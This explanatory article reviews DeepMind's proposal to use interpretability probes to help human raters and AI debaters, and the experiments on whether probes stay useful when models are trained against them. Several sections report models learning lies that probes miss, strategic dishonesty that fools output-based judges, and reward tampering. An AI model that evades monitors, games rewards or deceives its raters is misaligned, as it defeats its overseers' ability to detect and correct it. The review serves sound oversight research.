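# Interpretability tools in amplified oversight, and whether they survive being trained against

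## What does Google DeepMind propose, and what is amplified oversight?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest that tools which read a language model's internal state could help people judge AI outputs that are too hard to check unaided. For example, a tool could mark the claims a model is least confident in, or help one AI in a debate show that the other is lying. They add that such tools must resist gaming by the model they inspect, and that training a model against a tool makes the tool unreliable as evidence that the model is safe.

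The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan is designed for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Much of it concerns misalignment, which the paper defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The first defence is good oversight during training, so that the model earns reward for the behaviour people actually want. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, supports that defence and several others.

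### Where human ratings run out

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method works because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. For example, a rater can recognise a good summary without being able to write it.

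That advantage shrinks as the outputs get harder to assess. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Raters who cannot assess the content still have to give a rating, so they may rely on surface features. Reward models have a documented bias towards longer answers, and Shah and colleagues think tired or overstretched raters may add to it by treating length as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to favour answers that match their own views. In one experiment the paper describes, a user told a model whether they liked an argument before asking for comments on it, and the model's evaluation agreed with the user 80% of the time. When a rater cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training rewards both equally.

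### The two-part aim

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people judge AI outputs. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they (1) understood all the AI's reasons for choosing that output and (2) could think about the verdict for as long and as well as necessary. The first condition deals with missing information, and the second is needed because a judge can have every relevant fact and still reason badly from it.

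Google DeepMind uses "reasons" to mean any factor inside the system or its training that shaped the output, even one the model cannot put into words but a classifier reading its internals could detect. Most methods of amplified oversight depend on AIs producing explanations or arguments, as DeepMind acknowledges, but some inferences have no short explanation. For example, a model may simply have absorbed a statistical pattern from a vast dataset. This seems a good reason to bring interpretability into oversight, although DeepMind does not make this argument where it proposes doing so.

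The simplest method is critique. Suppose an AI has drafted a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. A second AI trained to find flaws could point to a few lines, and a person could then quickly judge whether they are really flawed. There is decent evidence that critiques help on ordinary tasks. In 2024 work that DeepMind cites, raters with AI critiques caught more bugs in model-written code than raters without them.

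But a critique can also be wrong, and the rater may be unable to tell. Debate addresses this by adding a critic of the critic. Two AIs point out flaws in each other's claims before a judge, each trying to win. If one debater insists that a clause in the contract protects the client, the other can quote the definition, hundreds of pages earlier, that makes the clause meaningless. The judge only has to follow the line of argument the debaters pursue, while good debaters consider the whole tree of possible arguments when choosing their moves. In an idealised mathematical model, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, a feasible amount of computation) can, with optimal debaters, decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is far larger than the class of problems such a judge could solve alone.

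Debate depends on it being harder to avoid getting caught in a lie than to refute one. Whether this holds is an open question, and it can fail in at least one known way. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many sub-claims, only one of which is false. If neither debater knows which one it is, the honest debater can only guess.

In Shah and colleagues' summary, debate experiments up to 2024 had mixed results. Most used a reading-comprehension task in which only the debaters could see the full text. Two early studies with human debaters found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate helped with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. Training AI debaters through self-play raised judge accuracy by about 4%. When the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak judge model directly.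 Shah and colleagues still plan to focus their amplified oversight work most heavily on debate, largely because of its theoretical properties.

### Activations and probes

A language model is a neural network with many layers. As it processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The model uses the information in these activations to choose its next word, and some of that information never appears in what it writes. Here, an interpretability tool is one that uses the activations to infer what the model represents or is doing.

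The most basic such tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one thing from the activations. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects truthful and deceptive answers with labels, runs the model over them, records the activations at some layer and fits the classifier to predict the labels. In the linear version this is ordinary logistic regression. With *h* for the list of activations, *w* for a list of learned weights and *b* for a learned constant, the probe computes

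*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

and *p* is its estimate of the probability that the answer is deceptive. The language model itself stays unchanged. Because the model has already done the hard work of processing the text, running the probe takes little more than a weighted sum, which can cost far less than asking a second language model to read the output.

A probe may score well by detecting something that merely accompanied deception in the training examples, such as a topic or a tone. The standard procedure also does not test whether the model uses the feature the probe detects. For these reasons, Shah and colleagues class probing as a low-confidence technique.

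Probing is also supervised, so the researcher decides beforehand which concept to look for. Dictionary learning is an unsupervised alternative. It breaks activations down into combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then work out what the entries stand for, though some are hard to interpret. Both techniques look for concepts. Circuit analysis is harder because it tries to work out the algorithm the model uses to combine its concepts and reach an answer.

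### What the passage on amplified oversight asks for

Google DeepMind makes the proposal in five short paragraphs of Section 6.6.2, which covers six possible uses of interpretability. The first paragraph gives the two applications. Tools could annotate a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), for example by highlighting the claims the assistant is least confident in, so that a rater can question it. Debaters could also use the tools to argue that an opponent is "lying or misleading the judge".

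For the other five uses, the paper asks how much confidence a technique must give in its conclusions. For amplified oversight, it says the tools should instead be "somewhat adversarially robust", so that the model does not just learn how to break them. A tool may be useful without giving high confidence, provided it gives some signal and the model does not reward hack that signal.

An example with invented numbers shows why these are different properties. Suppose the model loses one point of reward each time a probe flags an answer. Probe A flags 60% of deceptive answers and 10% of truthful ones, and those rates stay the same whatever the model learns. The model then loses half a point more on average for lying than for telling the truth, so training can push it toward honesty. Probe B is much more accurate at first, flagging 99% and 1%, but it misses lies in one particular style. If the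 model happens to lie in that style, it avoids the penalty and training reinforces the habit, so Probe B may eventually become worthless.

The paper refers to Section 4.2.3 for reward hacking, but that section doesn't use the term. It defines specification gaming, in which a flawed reward function or flawed training data gives the system incentives "inconsistent with the wishes of its designers". Elsewhere the paper uses the two terms to mean much the same thing, which is earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The paper illustrates this with an experiment in which models that trained on minor forms of gaming, such as flattering the user, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. Once a tool's verdict influences a rating, and the rating influences training, the tool's errors become part of the specification, and the model can game them like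 any other flaw.

The same paragraph ends with the warning about assurance, meaning evidence for deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A fragile tool is a particular problem in this application because training against it also makes it unreliable for assurance later.

Interpretability tools mainly need to find concepts, though finding algorithms may matter in nuanced cases. The tools should use few resources per data point, since developers would have to run them on a great many outputs. They should also cover a wide range of topics, because Google DeepMind does not want to rely on a tool working outside the kind of data it was built on. The company therefore infers that unsupervised methods may be more useful.

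### How this compares with the other uses

An alignment evaluation tests whether a finished model is misaligned, even if it behaves well in order to pass. Shah and colleagues think low-confidence interpretability tools can still add something to such a test. But they require high confidence if a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) is to rely heavily on the result, and they judge interpretability to be "very far" from providing it. Tools that help a rater have to meet a different standard, which is that their signal survives training.

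Faithful reasoning, where the goal is to check that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, is closer to amplified oversight. Low-confidence techniques are good enough for checking. For training against an interpretability-based metric, Google DeepMind again asks for robustness to optimisation, adding that high-confidence techniques are more likely to have it. This is in slight tension with the passage on amplified oversight, which treats robustness as something a low-confidence tool might have. The two statements are compatible, but together they make the requirement for amplified oversight harder to meet than it first appears.

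The paper also summarises the uses in a table. These are four of its six rows, without the column on understanding versus control. A plus sign means the other kind of technique is also useful but has lower priority.

| Goal | Confidence | Concept or algorithm | Supervised? | How context-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment evaluations | Any | Concept+ | Either | Either |
| Faithful reasoning | Any | Concept+ | Supervised+ | Either |
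| Monitoring | Any | Concept+ | Supervised+ | General |
| Amplified oversight | Complicated | Concept | Either | Specific |

The table's last row does not quite match the prose. "Specific" suggests a narrow tool, whereas the prose calls for wide coverage. The label probably means that a tool only has to work in the domain where the model trains or operates, though that domain is described as "often quite broad". "Either" is also odd, because the prose leans towards unsupervised methods and the table's notation allows for "Unsupervised+". Where the two differ, the prose is the better guide because it gives reasons.

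Another table rates seven families of techniques on criteria including confidence, specificity and scalability. None gets a high rating for confidence. According to the table, probing needs few resources but is supervised and fairly specific, while dictionary learning is unsupervised and general but needs many resources. The table does not separate the resources needed once to build a dictionary from those needed for each reading, which are what matter for oversight. It also has no column for robustness to gaming, the property the paper puts first for amplified oversight.

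Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the proposal, told Filan (2025) in episode 45 of the AI safety podcast AXRP that the goal was to lay out a research agenda and expose it to critique. Shah and colleagues write that interpretability "has not yet enabled applications like these". They are more optimistic in a section on guiding model behaviour, where they call existing methods more than sufficient to provide meaningful information and cite probes that reached at least 95% accuracy in conversations where the model had an incentive to lie. That figure measures detection and doesn't show what would happen if the model were trained against the probe.

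The passage on amplified oversight is a small part of a paper of more than a hundred pages. It reports no experiments and cites no outside work. The neighbouring passage on red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, cites a 2022 study in which highlighting the words that most influenced a model cut the time people needed to find such inputs by 35%. The paper gives no comparable figure for raters or debate judges.

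## How would reading a model's internals help a rater or a debater?

Google DeepMind's first suggestion is to highlight the claims in a reasoning trace that the model is least confident in. Raters rarely have time to check every step of a long trace, so highlights could help them choose which steps to question. This would work roughly as follows:

1. A second model splits the trace into separate claims.
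2. A probe reads the activations behind each claim and gives it a confidence score.
3. The interface highlights the claims with the lowest scores.
4. The rater questions those claims, for example by asking the model for support, looking up a source or redoing a calculation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trace contains 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and the rater has time to check 8. Checking 8 at random catches 4 × 8/40 = 0.8 errors on average. If the tool highlights 8 claims and 3 of the 4 errors are among them, a rater who checks those claims catches 3. The tool beats random checking whenever the highlighted claims contain more than a fifth of the errors on average, so it can help without being very accurate. But if the model becomes confident in its errors, none is highlighted and the rater catches none, which is worse than checking at random.

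Random checks don't have this weakness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses them to prove limits on how often a person will accept a false claim from a language model. In its example, a conference organiser tests a schedule against *J* requirements. If the schedule breaks any of them, one check chosen uniformly at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model argues. A rater could check four highlighted claims and four random ones from the other 36. If the highlighted claims contained no errors, the random checks would still catch 0.44 errors on average.

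All these figures depend on raters recognising an error once they look at it. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### How well probes find wrong claims

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that detect fabricated names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. They generated answers to thousands of fact-seeking prompts and had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, label each detail as supported or not. They trained a linear probe to predict the labels from the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word). Each detail's score is the highest score among its tokens. A second version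 adds LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's layers. These improve detection but can change what the model writes.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.90. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fabricated detail above a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUC of 0.71 and takes much more compute.

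The table gives the share of fabricated details each method found when it wrongly flagged 10% of supported details. The last column applies these rates to the 40-claim trace.

| Method | Fabricated details flagged | Wrong claims flagged, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 30% | 1.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 1.6 |
| Linear probe | 65% | 2.6 |
| LoRA probe | 72% | 2.9 |

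Each method would also flag 3.6 of the 36 correct claims on average, so a rater with eight checks could usually check every flagged claim. Catching 3 of the 4 errors is therefore only slightly optimistic for current probes, if claims in a reasoning trace behave like details in a factual answer.

Probes that detect fabricated names may not help a rater or debater find faulty reasoning. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are relational, meaning that the people and events are real but the stated connection between them is false. Their method can miss these errors, and a faulty inference in a reasoning trace is often of this type. Their linear probe did reach an AUC of 0.86 on maths problems without any maths in its training data, which suggests that it detects something broader than fabricated names. But that test scored whole solutions, so it doesn't show that the probe can find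 the wrong step.

The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and when the researchers planted known errors in text, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for deployment. When they used a probe to stop a model from answering, reducing fabrications meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. False alarms do less harm when the probe is used for highlighting, because each one only wastes one of the rater's checks.

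Accuracy also varies a lot with the material. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports on a probe for statements that a source document doesn't support. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), the probe on Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 score of 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on a set of synthetic contradictions. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that get flagged, and 1 is perfect.)

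The worst case in the 40-claim example, where the model is confident in its errors, can occur without any training against the tool. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to sample several answers and see whether they agree. According to *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a probe for uncertainty in individual passages, the estimated uncertainty is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample. A probe trained on externally checked facts might do better on such claims, but only if the activations contain some sign of the error.

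### What people do with the highlights

There is less evidence that highlighting helps people, and some evidence against it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

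Shaded words made participants agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step, the closest match to DeepMind's proposal, made participants check the answer less through web searches and links. This is a bad sign, because the highlights are supposed to prompt checking. No display reliably improved accuracy. However, the scores came from word probabilities or the model's own statements, not from activations, and each display used a different method. The study therefore can't separate the effect of more detailed information from the effect of how the researchers produced or displayed it.

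*SpanUQ* warns that readers may also assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. In the 40-claim trace, the 32 unmarked claims contain one error in the good case and all four in the bad case.

Studies of other kinds of AI assistance have found similar problems. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of amplified oversight for fact-checking, some raters saw an AI assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning. When the assistant was wrong, they did worse than they had without help. Also showing raters the assistant's confidence did not remove this effect.

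*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for people checking AI-generated answers: the full source document, passages retrieved from it, and an AI explanation of whether the source supported the answer. Participants worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They were also faster with the explanations, but relied on them too much and became less accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

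Highlighting can also help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which programmers finished tasks faster when a tool highlighted code they were likely to need to edit. None of these results comes from testing a probe, so they are only tentative evidence, but they favour highlights that take the rater to a source they can check, without giving a verdict.

### A lie detector in a debate

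DeepMind's second suggestion is that debaters could use interpretability tools against each other. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, described a version of this five years earlier in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In that version, a model called Alice trains to win debates against a copy of itself, Bob, before a human judge. Each debater can question earlier versions of the other. Alice can also inspect the internals of an earlier Bob and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking.

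In the simplest use of a probe, Alice would point to one of Bob's statements and cite its high deception score. But if Alice reports the score herself, she can invent it, and a judge who can't follow the argument can't check it. The judge, or a developer whom neither debater controls, therefore has to record the activations and run the probe. They must also choose the probe and its threshold before the debate, so that Alice can't try many versions and pick the most damaging result.

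Alice could still choose which readings to cite. Suppose Bob makes 50 truthful statements and the probe wrongly flags 5% of such statements. The probe will produce 2.5 false flags on average, and Alice could cite those without mentioning the other readings. The judge should see every reading, or at least be told how many Alice requested.

The judge also has to consider how common lies are. If one statement in ten is a lie, and the probe flags 99% of lies and 5% of truthful statements, 1,000 statements produce 99 correct flags and 45 false ones. A flag would be right 69% of the time, so it is useful evidence but shouldn't settle the debate.

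### Deception probes before any training against them

The 99% and 5% are close to what Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. Some models respond to harmful requests by deliberately giving instructions that look dangerous but don't work. These fakes fooled every output-based judge the researchers tested. The researchers trained linear probes on examples in which a model presents the same fact honestly or dishonestly. On three 32-billion-parameter models, the probes flagged over 99% of the fakes and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

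This comparison is fairly easy, because the fakes all answered harmful requests and the control answers didn't, so a probe that only detected harmful topics could also score well. In a second test that deals with this better, Panfilov and colleagues gave the models maths problems with harmful themes and told them to answer dishonestly. They compared cases where the model gave a wrong answer to a problem it could otherwise solve with cases where it ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probes had F1 scores of 96% on QwQ-32B, 80% on Nemotron-32B and 73% on Qwen3-32B, but only 8% on the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

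The probe also appears to detect something the model uses. Pushing QwQ-32B's activations along the probe's direction could reduce dishonest maths answers to 5% or increase them to 96%. This partly answers the worry that probes only find correlations.

A debater who can already see its opponent's reasoning might gain little from a probe, because GPT-5 did about as well as the probes on average by reading the models' written reasoning. The probes also gave no meaningful signal on models whose written reasoning didn't reflect how they reached their answers, which is when a debater would most need another source of evidence. And a debater would need a score for a single statement, but the probes averaged their scores over the whole response, so these results don't show how accurate a single-statement score would be.

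### Errors and tricks that are not lies

A lie detector can only help if the opponent is lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The second condition excludes sincere errors. Shah and colleagues likewise separate misalignment from mistakes, where the AI doesn't know that it is causing harm. If Bob sincerely believes a false claim, a good lie detector won't flag it, and the judge may wrongly treat the missing flag as support for the claim.

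Obfuscated arguments, in which a false claim is split into steps and neither debater knows which step is wrong, are a harder version of this problem. Judging by how the detectors work, not by experimental results, a lie detector would miss the bad step because neither model represents it as false. Confidence scores may not help either. If a model is 99% confident in each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, yet no single step stands out.

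A reading could still help if the debater knows that its conclusion is false. The probe might flag the conclusion even though it flags none of the steps, which would give the judge a reason to distrust the argument without showing where it fails. If the debater also believes the conclusion, the probe can't help in this way.

A debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence can change how people interpret it, and cites work in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on direct falsehoods. A probe for false statements could miss this, so DeepMind's proposal would also need a tool that detects the intent to mislead.

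Debate creates the opposite problem, because a lie detector might constantly flag a debater for following the rules. As Hubinger notes, the second debater has to defend the second-most-probable answer, so it makes arguments it doesn't believe. The judge could still use the flags to infer which answer the model believes, but a verdict based on them would be right only if that belief is. Hubinger also worries about how debaters would learn to use the tools, since practice at catching deception seems to require deceptive models.

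No published experiment appears to have given debaters or judges such readings. A search of preprints posted since January 2025 found none, though it could have missed work published elsewhere. The nearest evidence concerns AI agents that use interpretability tools to investigate other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current tools such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) give these agents no clear gains.

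It's also unclear how human judges would use the readings. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence reached the right verdict more often than others. This is only an association, and activation readings are much less familiar than physical evidence. Judges might give them too much weight, as the fact-checking raters did with their assistant's verdicts.

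## Does training on a tool's verdict make a model honest or teach it to hide?

In experiments, training on a tool's verdict has produced both honest models and models that tell lies the tool misses. The outcome depended mainly on how many lies the tool caught, whether the model was trained on its own answers, and how far training could move it from an honest starting point.

### A deception alarm for labellers

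In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) added a lie detector to the step where labellers choose between answers. Cheap labellers can't spot lies and tend to prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers spot lies and prefer the truth. The detector, a probe, checks every answer, and only flagged answers go to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving labellers a probe-based "deception alarm" is equivalent, because the same person would miss a lie without the alarm and catch it with one.

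This makes the experiment a fairly close test of DeepMind's proposal, but the experiment assumes an alerted rater always finds the lie. In a contract of several thousand pages, an alerted rater might still miss the clause that matters.

The dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each gives the model a role, background facts that include one it has a reason to hide, and a question with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks a company's AI app about rumoured problems with its recommendations. The background includes a log of the app recommending unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this and the deceptive one denies it.

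The experiment had four steps:

1. Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels in place of expensive review.
2. They ran the probe on most of the remaining examples and gave each answer a reward: 2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie. A formula standing in for the labellers then picked the preferred answer in each pair.
3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on these choices.
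4. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers to new questions were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

### When lying pays

The formula in step 2 is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning the comparison:

P(lie preferred) = e^(reward for lie) / (e^(reward for lie) + e^(reward for truth))

An unflagged lie wins with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, and a flagged lie with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or 12%. Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the flagged lie, but *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same rewards, gives the correct 12%.

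Suppose the probe catches lies at a fixed rate *t*. This is its true positive rate, the share of deceptive answers it flags. The average reward for lying is then

−1 × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*

The truth earns a reward of 1, so lying has a higher expected reward only when 2 − 3*t* > 1, or *t* is below one third. Counting comparisons instead of rewards gives a similar threshold, because lies win more than half of them only when *t* is below about 38%. By this reasoning, a probe that catches half of all lies should be good enough.

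The break-even calculation fails for on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers during training and earns reward for them. Models trained this way turned mostly deceptive once *t* fell below about 0.7 to 0.75. The calculation fails because *t* describes the lies in the dataset, and the model can learn to write different ones.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can reinforce a lie even when lies receive less reward than truthful answers on average. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a truthful answer scores 1, a lie the probe misses scores 2, and a lie it flags scores −1. If four answers are truthful and the probe flags three of the four lies, the group's average is 0.375. The lies average only −0.25, but training reinforces the missed lie most, because it scores 1.625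 above the group's average and each truthful answer scores 0.625 above it. As training repeats this selection, the probe flags a smaller share of the model's lies, and lying can start to score higher on average than telling the truth.

This example is simplified. The model trains on a reward model's scores and never receives these rewards directly, so it can exploit only the probe errors that the reward model has learned from the labellers' choices. An accurate probe leaves few unflagged lies in the data, so the reward model may never learn to give them high scores.

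Cundy and Gleave tested a stronger reward model that learned from the exact rewards instead of the noisy choices. The language model then became honest only when the probe's true positive rate was above about 75%. With the ordinary reward model, the threshold in this comparison was about 60%, somewhat lower than in their main results. This suggests that a probe good enough for today's reward models could become inadequate as reward models improve.

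### Honest and deceptive outcomes

The table shows three of the trained models. The third column shows how often a lie would win a comparison at that true positive rate, calculated with the formula above. This is roughly how often a model would lie if it copied the labellers' preferences. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is an off-policy method, which means it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs and the model doesn't write new ones.

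| Training method | True positive rate | Comparisons won by the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test questions. Training with the 95% probe therefore made the model more honest than it was at the start, even though the cheap labellers preferred lies. Training with the 57% probe made it far more deceptive than it was at the start, and far more than the labels alone would explain.

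GRPO produced deception rates of over 85% at its worst, while DPO stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave think a model trained with DPO has trouble learning which lies get past the probe because it trains on only one pair of answers per question and gets no feedback on its own attempts. But they note that on-policy methods like GRPO usually produce better models, so developers have a reason not to choose DPO.

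Keeping the model close to an honest reference model also reduced deception. GRPO penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, or how much the two models' output probabilities differ. When the detector's true positive rate was around 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased. With a true positive rate of around 90%, the penalty mattered much less. So at the 70% rate, much of the honesty came from limiting how far the model could change, which only works if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong penalties are practical for frontier models, since developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

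Developers may still want a probe because random checks can miss too many lies. Cundy and Gleave consider a case with 120,000 answers, one tenth of them lies, and a probe that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. Training and using this probe takes about 18,000 expensive reviews. The same number of random reviews would catch only 15% of lies, which is below the one-third break-even point, so the model would still gain by lying. With the probe, the average reward for lying is −0.4, but only if the model doesn't learn to evade the probe. Random checks avoid this risk because they have no pattern of errors to learn.

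### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used only on-policy training and adjusted the penalty so that every model drifted about equally far from its reference. When the probe had a true positive rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was weaker for less accurate probes, and the largest model had only one training run.

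Missing even 14% of lies is a lot for a probe that catches 99% of them in the kind of data it was trained on. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 99.9%. They used this threshold for every model, and the more sensitive setting used during training might have caught some of the lies the probe missed.

Better oversight may explain only part of the improvement with size, because the larger models also started out more honest. Before any training, the smallest models in the study gave deceptive answers to about 80% of questions, and the largest to under 20%. In a statistical analysis, the honesty of the reference model mattered about as much as whether the reward model preferred undetected lies. A large model that started out dishonest might therefore do much worse than the trend suggests. But with true positive rates of 90% or more,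 undetected deception in the larger models fell below the level in their reference models, so the training seems to have helped too.

Using a larger model didn't make up for a weak probe. In a variant that used the model's own answers, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with a 60% probe answered 78% of the test questions deceptively.

The two studies' deception rates aren't directly comparable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used a stricter judge that also counts answers as deceptive if they mislead without contradicting the background. They used both judge prompts to score the same 200 answers from a model trained with a 70% probe. With the 2025 prompt, 57.5% of the answers were rated deceptive, compared with 74% with the new one. A human annotator agreed with the new prompt's rating in 28 of the 33 cases where the two differed. The 2025 figures for models trained with weak probes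 are therefore probably too low.

A bigger practical problem is the false positive rate, the share of truthful answers that the probe wrongly flags. When the probe's training data matched the task, it was below 3% for models larger than 1 billion parameters, at a true positive rate of 90%. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on a different set of lies, the false positive rate rose above 30% for Qwen models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached roughly 50% at a true positive rate of 99%.

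If 100 of 1,000 answers were lies, the second probe would flag 99 of the lies and 450 truthful answers, so the expensive labellers would have to review more than half of all answers. This matters for DeepMind's proposal, which needs tools that work across a wide range of topics.

One variant skips the review and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, including truthful ones. This could be necessary for outputs that nobody can check even after they are flagged. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary test, deception rose again at true positive rates between 90% and 100%, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this rise, even with a false positive rate of about 50%, and the variant did about as well as full review. That is encouraging, although the variant still punishes some honest answers.

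Both studies calculated the probe's scores from the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could affect its score only through the text it wrote. Both also used lies that a reader could identify from the background facts, so they are easier to check than the outputs DeepMind has in mind. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test reasoning models, whose long traces might make deception harder to detect.

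They also did not use the probe's score directly as a reward. Their related work section reports that models rewarded for lowering a monitor's score can learn to evade the monitor, although a strong enough penalty for drifting can prevent this.

### Using the reading as the reward

Two other studies used probes more directly, on behaviour less serious than lying. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and a probe picked the least and most toxic reply to each. Wehner and Fritz then used DPO to train the model to prefer the less toxic one. This cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with an average of ten. Picking the replies with a text classifier instead cut the share to 11%, but the classifier had an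 advantage because it also scored the results.

Another experiment added the probe's score as a penalty while the model trained on toxic comments, so training could lower the score by directly adjusting the model's activations. Without the penalty, training on these comments raised the toxicity rate to 38%, and the penalty reduced that only to 35%.

The test used 100 comments and one training run, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies and could easily be chance. DPO produced a larger reduction, but Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether it removed the toxic reasoning or only stopped it from appearing in the replies. For toxic comments, the replies may matter most, but a model that still reasons deceptively could be dangerous even if its replies don't show it.

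Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probe scores as the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and wanted to reduce fabricated claims in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their method works as follows:

1. Two probes find factual claims in an answer and estimate which are false.
2. The model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a response.
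3. Another probe estimates whether the retraction or correction dealt with the error. It learned this from the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search.
4. The reward is this probe's score multiplied by ratings for whether the response is readable and relevant.

The full system produced 58% fewer fabricated claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from corrections inserted mid-answer making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. So much more of the benefit came from using the probes while the model was answering than from training on them.

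The 10-point improvement still shows that rewarding a probe's reading can change behaviour in the intended direction. The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by making fewer claims. But Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and evaluated the final answers, so the results could miss errors that it consistently overlooks. Prasad and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by checking labels by hand.

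The method is also cheap. Calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini judge every response would have cost an estimated $344,000. Developers who need feedback on many outputs will have a strong incentive to use probes this way.

To make evasion harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. They conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier here than evading the probes, but say this might change with more training.

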